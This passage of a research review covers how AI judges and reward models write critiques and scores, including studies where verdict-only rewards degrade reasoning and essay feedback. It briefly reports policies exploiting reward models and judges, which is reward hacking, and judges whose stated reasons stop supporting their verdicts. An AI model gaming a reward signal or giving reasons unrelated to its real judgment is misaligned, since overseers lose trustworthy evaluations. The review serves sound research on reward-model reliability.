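During the first pass through the data, λ was 1, so the model learned only to write critiques. During the second pass, λ fell steadily from 1 to 0.1, which gave reward prediction increasing weight. Performance dropped when Yu and colleagues kept λ constant or reversed the order. They think that a model benefits from seeing many different critiques but overfits if it is trained to predict rewards for too long.

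They report that the finished model was 3.7% to 7.3% more accurate than standard reward models and prompted judges. In the most direct comparison, a standard reward model trained on the same preferences picked the better answer 86.4% of the time on a public test. The model that wrote critiques did so 89.6% or 90.5% of the time, depending on how it refined them. Poor critiques were much less useful. An earlier method that also trained on critiques and rewards, but didn't filter the critiques this way, reached 87.6%.

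The critiques improved as well. A smaller Llama model got 67.0% of the answers right when it corrected its reasoning using critiques from the original 70B model, and up to 74.3% when it used critiques from the trained model. Learning to score therefore didn't ruin the critiques, but we can't tell whether it helped, because Yu and colleagues don't report how useful the critiques would be from a model trained only to write them.

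### What happens when only the verdict earns a reward

In those experiments, the quality of the critique mattered during training. But many developers reward a judge only for its verdict, assuming that good reasons will follow. Several studies from 2026 found that the reasons got worse.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which people preferred one set of short advertisements to another. The rejected set broke a 100-character limit and left out the product's name. OpenAI's o3-mini picked the preferred set, but because it was labelled "Under 100 Characters" and used emoji. The larger o3 also picked it, after checking the lengths and finding that the other set lacked the name. A training program that scores only the verdict would give both judges the same reward.

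To measure the difference, Wang, Liu and colleagues broke experts' explanations into separate reasons and counted how many of them appeared among a judge's own reasons. They then trained judges with GRPO in two ways. Some earned a reward for the right verdict alone. Others earned

reward = (match with the experts' reasons) × (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0)

so a right verdict with irrelevant reasons earned nothing.

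| Training | Experts' reasons found, general tasks | Experts' reasons found, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Reward for the verdict | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Reward for the verdict and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

The judge rewarded only for its verdicts gave worse reasons after training. It praised one answer without comparing it with the other in 17.8% of its reasons before training and 62.0% after, while a judge also rewarded for its reasons almost never did this. The verdict-only judge also replaced specific evidence with remarks that could apply to almost any answer, such as that one was "more detailed". The decline didn't show in the reward for verdicts, which was nearly the same for both kinds of judge during training.

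The reverse failed too. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted those reasons. A judge apparently keeps its reasons and verdict consistent only when its training gives it an incentive to.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the worse reasons made critiques less useful. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro combine pairs of answers into new ones, guided only by a judge's critiques. One judge had learned from verdicts alone, and the other had also earned rewards for making the same main points as human critics. On programming problems, 82.3% of the new answers were right with critiques from the verdict-only judge, compared with 87.2% with critiques from the other. In maths, the figures were 67.0% and 68.4%. The worse reasons did make the critiques less useful, at least for code.

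The verdict-only judge also used 1,633 different verbs and adjectives in its critiques, against 4,436 for the judge with the extra reward. It relied more on words like "comprehensive" and "clear", while the other judge more often used words like "incorrect" and "unusable".

Rewarding the judges with a number thus made their written comments worse, which resembles crowding out more than any earlier result does. But Butler's pupils failed to use comments that someone else had written, whereas these judges stopped writing good comments of their own. The judges also never received a critique that the reward could have distracted them from. A simpler explanation is that writing careful reasons involves more checks and more ways to go wrong, and nothing in the training rewarded that extra work.

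Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdicts improved the reasons without making the verdicts worse, which supports this explanation. In both studies, judges trained with the combined reward also picked the better answer more often on separate tests, and policies trained on their scores did better too. On a creative writing test, a policy trained with the combined judge from Wang, Liu and colleagues scored 69.1%, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only judge. AI judges marked that test, so some of the gain may reflect those judges' preferences.

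Collecting human reasons for every judgment is expensive. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by sampling several judgments with the same correct verdict and checking which reasons are valid and support the verdict. Training a judge model to prefer the better reasons improved both its reasons and its verdicts. Because the verdicts in each set are identical, any difference in the training signal must come from the words.

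### Essay feedback gets worse as the marks get better

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same decline during training in automatic essay marking. In *Beyond Score Prediction*, they trained Qwen3.5-9B on nearly 13,000 school essays. For each essay, the model wrote feedback and then gave a mark. They measured its agreement with human markers on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, with large disagreements counting more than small ones. A judge assessed the feedback by answering yes-or-no questions from a list of 166, such as whether it covered the required points and cited evidence from the essay.

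| Model | Agreement on marks | Feedback quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.334 | 0.698 |
| Reward for the mark | 0.804 | 0.561 |
| Reward for the mark and feedback | 0.808 | 0.840 |

When the reward depended only on the mark, the model got much better at marking but worse at giving feedback. On one essay topic, its feedback improved briefly, from 0.640 to 0.702, before falling to 0.433. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model first used the feedback to work out the mark, then learned to predict the mark directly from the essay, so the feedback could get worse without affecting the reward.

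The feedback score in the last row is high partly because the same list of questions supplied the reward in training, though a different model did the judging. That objection doesn't apply to the fall in the row above, because the model in that run was never rewarded for satisfying the list. In a small check, judging by the list gave the same preference between two comments as an experienced evaluator in 40 of 43 cases.

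### Can a score change the reasons written after it?

In the work described so far, the critique came before the score, or the score was a reward that the critic never read. If a critic sees a score before it writes, the score could influence the critique more directly.

In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) had Llama and Falcon models review 98 pieces of health research that a British university was assessing internally. Specialists had already marked each piece from 1 to 4 and written a report on it. The models wrote one set of reviews without help and another after seeing the specialists' rounded average mark.

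Giving the models the mark made their own scores more accurate in every setting tested. The largest model, Llama-3.1-405B, produced scores that matched the specialists' 84.4% of the time with the mark and 63.9% without it. When Preiss and Yang supplied every possible mark from 1 to 4, right or wrong, the final score matched the supplied mark in only 32% of cases, so the models weren't simply copying it.

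The supplied mark also changed the tone of the reviews. When a model's first score was too low, the typical share of sentences about strengths rose by 5.6 percentage points if the mark corrected the score, but by only 2.1 points if the score stayed too low. When the first score was too high, language about the work being novel or world-leading typically became less common if the mark corrected the score, and slightly more common if it didn't.

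But a review can have a more suitable tone without giving better reasons. Preiss and Yang had another model check how many of the specialists' points appeared in the reviews, with half credit for a partial match. For papers that the models had first rated too highly, the reviews covered only 24% of the specialists' criticisms when the mark corrected the score, and 20% when it didn't. A low mark can apparently make a model's reviews less enthusiastic without making them identify what is wrong with the paper. For papers first rated too low, the reviews covered more than three quarters of the specialists' positive points whether or not the mark corrected the score.

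These figures come mostly from small models, and Preiss and Yang didn't check the automatic labels against experts' coding of the reviews. Most of the papers were also fairly good, since the university had picked them as candidates for a national assessment. The comparisons also don't prove that the change in tone caused the change in score, or the reverse, because a model produced both in the same response.

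Still, the results are a reason to have a critic write its critique before it sees or chooses a score, as Opus 4.1 did in Ye and Benton's experiment. Anyone testing whether scores crowd out critiques would also need to write the critiques first and add the scores later. Otherwise a change in the learner's behaviour might come from a change in the critiques.

### Can a score do without the words?

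If a model needs its critique to work out a score, removing the critique should make the score less accurate. Jin and colleagues tested this by training another version of their essay marker to give only a mark. Its average agreement with human markers was 0.8036, compared with 0.8043 for the version that wrote feedback first. On individual essay topics, the two versions differed by up to about 0.02, with each ahead on some topics. This fits the idea that, by the end of training, the model no longer needed the feedback to mark an essay.

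Writing feedback before the score can even reduce agreement with human markers. In *FeedEval*, Chu, Kim and Yi (2026) trained two models to mark separate qualities of school essays, such as word choice and organisation. The training examples included feedback written by GPT-5.1, selected as the best of eight versions. They compared putting the feedback before the score with putting it after. The table shows average agreement with human markers on the same kind of scale as before.

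| What the model wrote | Llama3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 0.528 | 0.689 |
| Each score before its feedback | 0.580 | 0.692 |
| Each score after its feedback | 0.521 | 0.656 |

Both models did worst when they wrote the feedback before the score. This may be because GPT-5.1 had seen the human marks when it wrote the example feedback, while the smaller models had to write similar feedback without knowing the mark. If they began by describing a mediocre essay as strong, the score that followed would probably be too high. Chu and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they note that the order also affects other models that produce explanations and predictions together.

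Llama's better result when each score came first is more surprising, because the feedback on a quality came too late to help with its score. Practising feedback during training may have taught Llama more about essays, much as critique fine-tuning taught models to solve problems by having them criticise solutions. The feedback on one quality could also have helped with the score for the next. For Qwen, putting each score before its feedback made almost no difference compared with giving scores alone.

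Neither essay study supports the idea that a score depends on the critique written next to it. Yet Yu and colleagues got better scores from a model that wrote critiques first, and in Ye and Benton's experiment the reward model that wrote no critiques was the easiest to exploit. The quality of the critiques and the type of task probably each explain part of this disagreement. A model that has seen thousands of school essays on the same eight topics can learn what a typical essay with a score of 4 looks like, while a reward model for open-ended questions has to score answers unlike those in its training data.

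The tests also measured different things. The essay studies measured accuracy on ordinary essays, whose authors weren't trying to please the model. Ye and Benton trained a policy against the reward model, so its stories changed in whatever way raised the score. A judge can do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second. In Lyu and colleagues' study, a policy exploited a judge that was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers. Jin and colleagues' markers agreed with people equally well with and without feedback, but nobody has trained a policy against each version to see whether one is easier to exploit.
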